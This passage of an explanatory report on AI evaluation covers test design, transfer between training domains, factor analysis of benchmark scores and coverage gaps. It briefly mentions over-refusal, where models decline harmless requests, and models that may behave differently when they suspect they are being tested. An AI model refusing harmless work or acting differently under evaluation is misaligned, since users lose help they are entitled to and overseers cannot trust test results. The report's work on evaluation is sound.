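| Brittle | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| All | 868 | 132 | 1,000 |

Of the 868 models that pass, 588 are robust, so a pass raises the estimate from 60% to about 68%. Of the 132 that fail, only 12 are robust, so a failure cuts the estimate to about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

P(robust | pass) = (0.6 × 0.98) / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70) ≈ 0.68.

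A brittle model fails the test 30% of the time, and a robust model fails it 2% of the time. A failure is therefore strong evidence that a model is brittle, because it is 15 times as likely from a brittle model as from a robust one. But both kinds usually pass, and a pass is only 1.4 times as likely from a robust model, so testers will learn little from most results.

A pass and a failure are equally strong evidence when robust models pass exactly as often as brittle ones fail. If robust models pass 85% of the time and brittle ones 15%, a pass raises the estimate to 89% and a failure lowers it to 21%. On a very hard question, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. With pass rates of 30% and 2%, a pass raises the estimate to 96%, while a failure lowers it only to 52%. If both kinds of model pass equally often, as with counting to 20 for most current models, neither result changes the estimate.

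Several passes can be strong evidence. Ten passes in a row would raise the estimate to about 98%, but only if the questions are independent. Ten lists of mangoes in the same wording are closer to one question asked ten times, so testers should vary the wording, the items and the length.

The value of the test also depends on how high the estimate must be for the company to release the model. If the company will release the model whenever the estimate is above 50%, the single counting question matters, because a failure would stop the release. If it requires 70%, the question is useless on its own, since even a pass leaves the estimate at 68%.

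### When a failure has another cause

The calculation assumes that a failure is evidence of the model's competence or lack of it, but a failure may instead come from how the model receives text. Models receive text as tokens, which can be whole words, so they have no direct access to the letters. Burnell and colleagues compare this to a flawed sense that loses information, and give models' trouble with spelling as an example.

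Tokens and separators can affect counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, one frontier model counted up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, so such a test is better for comparing models than for measuring how far any one of them can count.

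Other causes lie inside the model. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced one counting failure to a specific step in the computation. According to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), the model reached the right count, but a late stage of processing overwrote it. A behavioural test can't distinguish such a model from one that never had the right count.

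*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models counted letters in words with close to the 33% accuracy of random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "1". If most of the test words had contained the letter once, these models would have scored well with little or no counting.

Causes of failure unrelated to reasoning weaken the evidence from a failure but not from a pass. Suppose that a bad separator makes both kinds of model fail one in ten of the questions they would otherwise have passed. A pass still raises the estimate to 68%, because the separator lowers both pass rates in the same proportion, but a failure lowers it to 32% instead of 9%. Testers who see a surprising failure should therefore repeat the item in another format before drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning.

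If customers paste in lists with unusual separators and get wrong totals, the product has a fault, whether or not the model reasons well.

### Tools and costs

A model that cannot count reliably can write code to count. Arkoudas anticipated this argument for relying on tools and called it circular, because deciding which tool to use, and how, requires planning and reasoning. Arkoudas also thought it naive to expect general language models to plan with any success. That prediction has held up poorly, since models now work for many hours on engineering tasks with tools of all kinds.

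Ball and colleagues are still correct on the narrower point that a tool helps only when the model uses it. Suppose a model counts correctly 70% of the time without code and 99.9% of the time with it, and uses code for nine lists in ten. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 97%. To raise that, the company would have to get the model to use code more often, and further tests of counting without code would not help much.

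A product test should include the customer's tools, but a tool can replace the ability that testers wanted to use as an indicator. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Testers should also run an item without the tool if it is meant to reveal something about the model's own reasoning.

Tests also cost money and take up people's attention. Simple counting items are cheap because a program can write and mark them, but somebody still has to vary them sensibly and read the wrong answers. Extra computing may also be wasted. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* compared 77 models with their written reasoning switched on and off. With it on, the models typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far they could count was zero.

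### Whether training in mathematics improves anything else

The last objection is that skills may not transfer. If training in one subject improved performance in all the others, a good mathematics score would be evidence about untested abilities. Otherwise, each ability would need its own test.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. It measured transfer by dividing a model's relative gain in another field by its relative gain in mathematics. If a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a gain of 50%) and its coding score rises from 30 to 36 (20%), transfer to coding is 40%. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields.

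The method of training seemed to matter most, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it tried the problems itself and was rewarded for correct answers.

| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
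| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation made the model much worse at ordinary tasks, while reinforcement learning improved its scores in all three groups. (The paper reports an average of 60.0 for science, coding, planning and medicine after reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

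About two thirds of that second gain, in the middle row, comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, on which the untrained model scored 10.7%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same untrained model on ACPBench and got 54.3%, so much of the apparent gain in planning probably came from how Huan's team ran the untrained model. Without ACPBench, the average gain in that row is about 10 points, not 21.

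Cheng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two different models on the same mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B before | After | Gemma-3-12B before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
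| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Both models improved at mathematics, but on everything else in the table, one improved and the other got worse. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Still, a company that saw only the mathematics scores would not have known that one model had got better at reasoning about time and the other worse.

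Cheng and colleagues explain this by the strategies a model chooses. Reinforcement learning makes it favour strategies that worked in training and drop the others. In the idealised version of their theory, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is

(share of favoured strategies that work there) / (share of all favoured strategies),

where the shares are those of the model before training. Suppose a model tackles scheduling problems with equations 50% of the time, by listing every option 30% of the time, and with a timeline 20% of the time, and training in mathematics favours the first two. If only equations work on a new task, the chance of success rises from 50% to 50/80, or about 63%. If only a timeline works, it falls from 20% to zero.

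The researchers found some support for this in 240 questions from six benchmarks. Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model, so training did not simply narrow its choices.

Transfer can also run in only one direction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one of four subjects at a time. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised its mathematics score by 18 to 24 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics itself. But training on mathematics raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while training on logic raised it to 98%. A rise in a mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that a model has got better at logic.

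Later training can undo earlier gains. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score dropped from 38% to 25%. Developers therefore have a good reason to test abilities that an update was not meant to change.

Other studies make it even harder to guess a model's abilities from the subjects it was trained on. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Training the students on coding or science questions generally improved their mathematics too, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

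Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained on one or two subjects. Leading models are far larger and train on many subjects at once. Their abilities may therefore rise and fall together more closely, but no one should assume this without measuring it.

### When an unneeded ability earns its place

An ability that the product doesn't use is worth testing if the testers can name a likely result that would change what the company does. Testers can meet this condition most easily with the component argument. Counting, for example, deserves perhaps 50 of the company's 1,000 items, in several formats and at the lengths found in real invoices, because if the model failed, the company would have it count with code.

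Testers should include an indicator only if, in current models, it correlates with something they care about and the developer has not trained for it. An easy item meant to expose shortcuts should be closely related to an impressive result that the developer relies on. For instance, if the model does very well on hard scheduling problems, a few questions about which of two meetings comes first are a quick check.

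Counting the letters in a word is a borderline case. For office work, a test of this ability mostly measures how the model receives text, so the company can leave it out. A spelling tutor needs the ability, since a seven-year-old may well ask how many s's are in "possess". Results on telling metronomes apart are much less likely to change the plans for either product.

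## Do tests with different names measure different abilities?

Twelve benchmarks with different names could all rank models in the same order. Scores on a test of temporal reasoning could also correlate more closely with scores on a vocabulary quiz than with scores on another test of temporal reasoning. Researchers check for both problems by giving the same tests to many models and comparing the results.

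Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity, and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity. Bean and colleagues list both among the ways to assess construct validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, the results are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

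### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, which psychologists used to group human abilities, works on models' scores too. In its simplest form, it assumes that a model's score on a test is

x = λg + e,

where g is the model's level on one hidden factor, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e is everything peculiar to the test, such as odd wording or luck. Scores and levels are in standard deviations from the average model. If the assumption holds, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

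Suppose tests of deduction, mathematics and time have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single shared factor. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for deduction and mathematics, 0.63 for deduction and time, and 0.56 for mathematics and time. Researchers see only the correlations, so they calculate the loadings from them. The square of deduction's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The factor therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in deduction scores, but only 49% in scores on the time test.

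If a second test of time also has a loading of 0.7, a single factor predicts that the two tests of time will correlate at 0.49. If they correlate at 0.80 instead, they share something that g does not cover, and the researchers need a second factor. The extra correlation would be evidence for a separate temporal ability.

The method produces only numbers. Someone then has to name each factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it, and the name can be wrong.

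### From three factors to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the earliest attempt at this with language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The name "reasoning" fits the third factor only loosely. Two mathematics tests had loadings of 0.96 and 0.86 on it, but two deduction tests had only 0.40 and 0.28, and BBQ, a test meant to detect social bias, had one of the highest loadings.

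In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used data from 591 models to try to group tests by human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to Kearns, that grouping did not fit the data. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

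A general factor may simply reflect differences in model size. Bigger language models tend to be better at most things, so two unrelated abilities could correlate because the sample contains both small and large models. Similarly, vocabulary correlates with shoe size among children of different ages because both increase with age.

Kearns examined this with 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and bigger models tended to score higher on it. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for about a quarter of the correlation.

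Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In a statistical model that includes size, three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance replace the dominant factor. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and levelling off, and the rescaled scores gave almost the same shares without size (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling, not the inclusion of size, must therefore have broken up the dominant factor.

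The three factors are still interesting for choosing categories, because Kearns's two tasks about time fell under different ones. Understanding dates was grouped with counting objects and other simple tasks that fairly small models could do. Understanding sequences of events was grouped with keeping track of shuffled objects, which mostly only the largest models could do. At least in these models, "temporal reasoning" does not look like one ability, so testers should probably report its parts separately.

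Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tests. The factors often didn't match the tests' names. MNLI and QNLI both test whether a model can tell if one text follows from or answers another, but they fell under different factors. The MATH benchmark shared a factor with a test of faithful summarising, apparently because both require exact detail. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, the same eight factors reappeared with little change. Some of the factors are weak, though. The highest loading of any test on the factor for social and ethical judgement was 0.38, so the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in that test's scores.

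### Why the number of factors depends on the rule

Factor analysis can extract almost as many factors as there are tests, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. Zhu took twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis as it stood on 6 July 2026. On these benchmarks, 421 configurations (each one model at one effort setting) had enough scores to include. The main analyses use only the 96 with scores on all twelve.

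Each of the twelve tests in Zhu's data counts as one unit of variation. The largest dimension accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units, or 79%, and the next for 0.91. Kaiser's rule keeps a dimension as a factor only if it accounts for more than one unit, so it keeps one. Parallel analysis compares each dimension with those found in same-sized tables of random numbers. In 95% of the random tables, the largest dimension was below 1.79 and the second was below 1.57, so this method also keeps one. The Bayesian information criterion, which favors a better fit but penalizes each added factor, selects four. The same scores therefore support one factor or four, depending on the rule, and no calculation can settle which rule is right.

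| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Factors kept, and why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3, the best balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 2, the grouping that fitted |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5, by parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not reported | 8, by Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variation |
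| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1, by parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule |

The rule is only one reason for the differences. Another is that Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu points out that this spreads a general ability over several factors, so none looks dominant. Finding eight uncorrelated factors therefore doesn't rule out a strong general factor.

The choice of tests also affects how many factors a study finds. A battery with only one test of causal reasoning cannot produce a causal factor, because a factor describes what several tests share. The 2023 team noted that HELM's designers had meant to test a variety of abilities, but their tasks seemed to measure only three. None of these counts is the number of abilities that models have, and Maimon's team says that eight is not the one correct number.

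### Reasoning tests against knowledge tests

The broadest check on whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

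Model rankings on capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks with the same label. Summarising was the only exception. Knowing whether a benchmark's makers called it a reasoning test or a knowledge test hardly helped the researchers predict how it would rank models.

They got a similar result from individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated the models' abilities from 80% of the answers and used those estimates to predict whether the remaining 20% were right. They did this once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then measured how often a right answer received a higher prediction than a wrong one. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, separate estimates should help most for pairs with one test of each.

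| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Two reasoning tests differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning test differed from a knowledge test. The last row is a useful control because it shows that the method can separate two concepts when models' scores on them diverge. Refusal tests check whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and the method detected this easily.

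Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities. Desai and colleagues did not control for the tendency of stronger models to do better at everything, which they acknowledge may drive many of the correlations. The labels are also broad, so the results do not show whether the tests distinguish deduction from, say, causal reasoning. Two tests that the 2023 team labelled as deduction were among the eight benchmarks dropped, because the rankings on them seemed to depend on whether a model followed the required answer format.

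### The way a test is marked

Format also mattered in the remaining benchmarks, which test reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Desai and colleagues sorted these by how they are marked: multiple choice, a free answer that must exactly match a reference answer, or a free answer judged by another language model. They then tested whether sharing a concept or a format predicted how closely two benchmarks' rankings correlated. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, tests judged by a language model and all others, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

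If a company buys twelve multiple-choice tests, their scores may therefore correlate partly because the tests share a format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed addressing this problem by testing each concept with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Here the testers could write questions on time and on deduction, and put each set in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. If the two versions of the time test correlated at 0.6, while the multiple-choice tests of time and deduction correlated at 0.8, the scores would depend more on the format than on the subject.

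Sometimes a whole benchmark seems to be mislabeled. A typical item in the bias benchmark BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model biased about gender might answer "John", but so might one that reasons carelessly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ's loading on the reasoning factor in 2023 had also suggested a link with reasoning.

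The mislabelling matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. A developer could improve that number by making the model better at reading questions, without making it less biased. The same check supports the label of OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, whose scores agreed far better with those of other over-refusal tests than with those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests.

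### Two checks that disagree

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid or practical work. One, GDPval, gives models professional tasks and has judges compare the results in pairs. The other three involve working in a computer terminal, following banking procedures and using software tools. Zhu checked in two ways whether these four measure anything beyond general ability.

The structural check tests whether the work benchmarks form a separate factor. Zhu first removed the trend over time, since later models score higher on nearly everything. Parallel analysis then kept only one factor, so the work benchmarks did not form their own.

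The predictive check hides one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven. Zhu compared predictions from the plain average of the eleven with predictions from three factors. For the work benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variation and the three factors for 81%. The factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). They also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. So a single average leaves out useful information in the scores, and not only for the work benchmarks.

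Both answers can be right. Two models can have the same average even though one is better at long tasks and the other is better at physics. The average predicts the same GDPval score for both, while separate factors predict a higher score for the first. Such differences may be real and still make up only a small part of the variation. In Zhu's data, the second dimension accounted for 0.91 tests' worth of variation, far below the threshold of 1.57 set by parallel analysis. With only 96 configurations, random numbers alone can produce quite large dimensions, so the structural check can detect only a big effect, whereas the predictive check can detect a small improvement if it recurs across many models.

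The improvement also depends on the prediction method. Zhu's main results come from ridge regression, a linear method in which each one-unit increase in a factor changes the prediction by a fixed amount. Another linear method gave almost the same gain, 0.036. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups at cut-off points and predict from the group. With these, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18.

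The linear results deserve more weight than the tree results. Tree methods need more data, and using three inputs instead of one gives them more chances to fit a coincidence among the 96 configurations. They also predicted worse than ridge regression when all the methods used only the average. The evidence that several factors predict better than one index is decent but not strong, because Zhu's plan did not specify a method in advance and, when Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three remained among the eleven predictors.

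Zhu's figure for the general factor also needs care. The largest factor carries 74.5% of the common variance when Zhu extracts three factors, but it would carry 100% by definition if Zhu extracted only one. Changing the scale of the scores raised the share to 91.8%, although a similar change broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data. Removing the trend over time lowered the share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is so large that the true drop could be zero. The largest factor alone predicted only 11% of the variation in the work benchmarks, far less than the plain average did. The twelve benchmarks are clearly strongly correlated, but the extracted factor is a poor substitute for a measurement of general ability.

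### What it costs to drop a test

If tests agree this much, the company may be tempted to save money by leaving some out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect on the total score. For n equally good tests with an average correlation of r,

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Reliability here means the share of the variation in the total that comes from what the tests have in common, as opposed to the quirks of each one. With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, twelve tests give

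(12 × 0.79) / (1 + 11 × 0.79) = 9.48 / 9.69 ≈ 0.978,

and eleven give 8.69 / 8.90 ≈ 0.976. Six tests would still give 0.958, and three would give 0.919. For ranking models by general ability, the twelfth test is close to worthless.

Suppose the test that the company drops is the one on time. The total loses 0.002 of its reliability, but this says nothing about how well the model reasons about time. If all the tests correlate at 0.79, the average of the remaining eleven accounts for

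(11 × 0.79²) / (1 + 10 × 0.79) ≈ 77%

of the variation in the missing test, which happens to match what Zhu found for the work benchmarks. The other 23% is invisible. A prediction of the missing score will typically be out by almost half a standard deviation. If models' scores on the time test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is an error of about 7 points. It is small enough for a rough ranking, but a company that has promised correct meeting times would want to know whether the model gets 97% right or 90%.

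### One cause, or several parts

How much a missing category matters depends on what the total is supposed to measure. If three thermometers are in the same bath, their readings all depend on one cause, the temperature of the water. If one is removed, the average of the other two still measures that temperature, a little less precisely. Statisticians call such readings reflective indicators.

Other scores are composites, meaning that their parts make up the thing being measured. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess a newborn baby by giving up to two points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These five need not correlate. Without breathing, the score would no longer measure the baby's condition as doctors define it, and measuring skin colour more precisely would not make up for the omission.

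A rise in a single test score can mean different things depending on whether the test is used to estimate general ability or to measure a specific skill. Suppose a developer trains a model on dates, and its score on the time test rises but nothing else improves. The higher score is misleading as an indicator of general ability, but it is a real improvement for someone who wants an office assistant, because the model will schedule meetings more accurately.

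Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It can treat them as reflective, so Spearman's principle applies and one good indicator can replace another. But the decision to release an assistant concerns a composite, because customers will need deduction, arithmetic and dates, and being good at one does not make up for being bad at another. If the testers leave out reasoning about dates, they can claim only that the model is fit for office work that doesn't involve dates.

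High correlations cannot show which of these descriptions is correct. As Zhu notes, they are equally consistent with a single ability and with several abilities that improve together as newer models come out. The testers have to choose a description based on the battery's purpose. They can then use the correlations to estimate the risk of leaving something out, since a part whose scores usually rise and fall with the others is safer to omit.

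### A high correlation does not make a model even

A correlation describes a group of models. It does not show that any one of them is equally good at two things. Here are invented scores for six models:

| Model | Deduction | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 60% |
| E | 90% | 70% |
| F | 95% | 45% |

Among the first five models, the correlation between deduction and time scores is 1.0, even though each model scores 20 points lower on time than on deduction. A correlation doesn't depend on the average level of either test, so it would still be 1.0 if every time score were 20 points higher.

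Model F is the best at deduction but below average at reasoning about time. Adding it lowers the correlation between the two tests to 0.72, which is still about as high as the average that Ilić and Gignac found. If F is the model inside the company's assistant, the two tests are not interchangeable, and more data about other companies' models would not change that. A researcher who saw only the correlation might conclude that they nearly are.

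Real models are uneven in this way too. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and found that their strengths on the eight factors differed substantially. In Zhu's data, predictions from the factors and a few facts about each model accounted for most of the variation in GDPval scores. But a version of Grok 4.3 with its reasoning switched off scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, and six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored markedly below their predictions.

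## How can a gap in coverage mislead?

If the company builds its assistant on model F and tests only deduction, it will see a score of 95% but won't learn that the model scores 45% on reasoning about time. Reasoning about time is then a coverage gap, which means that it matters to the judgement but the battery does not test it. The gap causes harm only if someone treats the 95% as a score for the whole job.

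### Five kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | What the company tests | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A missing category | Deduction, arithmetic and dates, all in text | Reading a seating plan from a photo |
| A missing facet | Whether the model can tell that a colleague hasn't heard about a new meeting time | Whether it then tells the colleague |
| A missing difficulty level | Timetabling puzzles that take an expert an hour | "Which is earlier, 9:30 or 10:15?", asked thousands of times |
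| A missing working condition | Single questions in English | A month of work with a real calendar, partly in Welsh |
| A test that measures something other than its name | "Chart reading", with every chart described in words | Looking at a chart |

In the summer of 2026, buyers who judged models by their text scores for reasoning and coding had no warning that a high-scoring model could do badly on visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, although Fable 5 did very well on leaderboards for reasoning and coding. Newer models have come out since.

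A model can be good at one part of reasoning about other minds and bad at another. *ToMAS* (2026), which is about failures in teams of AI agents, cites results in which models scored above 80% on understanding the situation they had to cooperate in, but below 40% on questions about what their partner knew. Some leading models could state a partner's belief but scored 0% on hard tasks where they had to act on it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models that reason before answering did better than others on beliefs and intentions, but not on desires. A company that used only false-belief tests, such as the Sally–Anne test, would have expected these models to do better on all three.

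Test suites tend to lose their easy questions because testers retire a benchmark once every model scores near the top. But a model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row, and a busy assistant may compare two times of day 100 times in a morning. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, which was not one of Google's, scored 92.4%.

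Most benchmarks don't test models under the conditions of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and if they behave differently when they do, the results don't show how they will behave for customers.

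Finally, a test may not measure the ability it is meant to cover, as when scores on the bias test BBQ track reasoning. GPQA Diamond is supposed to measure graduate-level science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on it when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The higher score partly reflects Opus 4.8's ability and the lower one partly reflects Anthropic's safeguards, so neither measures only Fable 5's ability in science.

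### What an untested fifth does to the total

Suppose the company's tests cover 80% of what customers will ask, and the model succeeds on 95% of that part. Its success on the other 20% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall success lies between

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 0% = 76%

and

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 100% = 96%.

If the tests cover a share c of the model's use and the model succeeds on a share s of that covered use, its overall success rate is between cs and cs + (1 − c). This range has width 1 − c, however well the model does on the covered part.

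Writing more items for the covered part only makes the 95% more precise. With 200 items, the margin of error is about three points either way, which widens the overall range to roughly 74% to 98%. With 20,000 items, the margin is about 0.3 points and the range is very nearly 76% to 96%. After that, another million items would make almost no difference. To narrow the range further, the company has to test more of the use:

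| Share of use tested, with 95% success | Lowest overall success | Highest overall success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 57% | 97% |
| 80% | 76% | 96% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

The company can also move to a higher row in this table without changing anything. If customers find new uses and the tested share falls from 80% to 60%, the worst case drops by 19 points while every test score stays the same.

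To promise 90% success overall, the company needs at least 70% success on the untested part, because 76% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The correlations between tests might make 70% a reasonable guess for a strong model, but such a guess can be wrong, as with model F.

The bound assumes that the test items resemble what customers ask. It also counts all failures equally. A missed court deadline does far more harm than a clumsy email, so even a gap of 1% can matter a lot if it includes such deadlines.

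### What public benchmarks leave out

Nobody knows what share of a general-purpose model's uses the tests cover, because nobody has a full list of those uses. But researchers can compare benchmarks with lists made for other purposes, such as the capabilities in the EU's Code of Practice or a government's catalogue of jobs.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the Code's 13 capabilities. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question after the researchers had checked its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597. It labelled 9,502 questions as testing "processing several kinds of input", far more than for any other capability. Only 851 tested long-horizon planning, 11 tested a model's reasoning about itself, and 5 tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight,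 copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

Even the count of 9,502 is misleading, because most of these questions are entirely in text. They refer to something visual, as when a geometry question describes its diagram, and 6,649 of them come from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A company that relied on the label would wrongly think it had tested vision thoroughly.

The zeros are less alarming than they look. An exam question can hardly show whether a model can copy itself, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they had little direct bearing on safety. Developers also run separate tests for some of these dangers, as their system cards show. The count is good evidence that a company can't meet the Code with well-known public benchmarks alone, but it is little guide to what the large developers test in private.

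*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the American labour market. The researchers took 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. Most of the effort had gone into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although they estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. They think benchmark designers favour work that is easy to specify and mark.

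In their figures, a benchmark's size has little to do with its coverage. WebShop has 12,251 tasks but covers only 8.7% of the catalogue's work domains, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

Such counts depend heavily on what is accepted as coverage. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks touched 85.4% of the catalogue's 41 general work activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks under the same 41 activities and found coverage for only 24. The other 17 were physical and managerial. Even 24 may be too high, because nine of the 21 benchmarks it lists under "Assisting and Caring for Others" are versions of MMLU, and a model can do well on a multiple-choice exam without being able to care for people.

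### Why people guess wrong about the rest

Most people will never see a list of what a test battery leaves out. They try a model on a few questions and guess how it will do on others, as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a better model can do worse in practice if it leads people to guess wrong.

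In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. People soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They see the second model do advanced calculus, assume it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of problem. If they give it equal numbers of each, it gets a third of the problems wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can and more.

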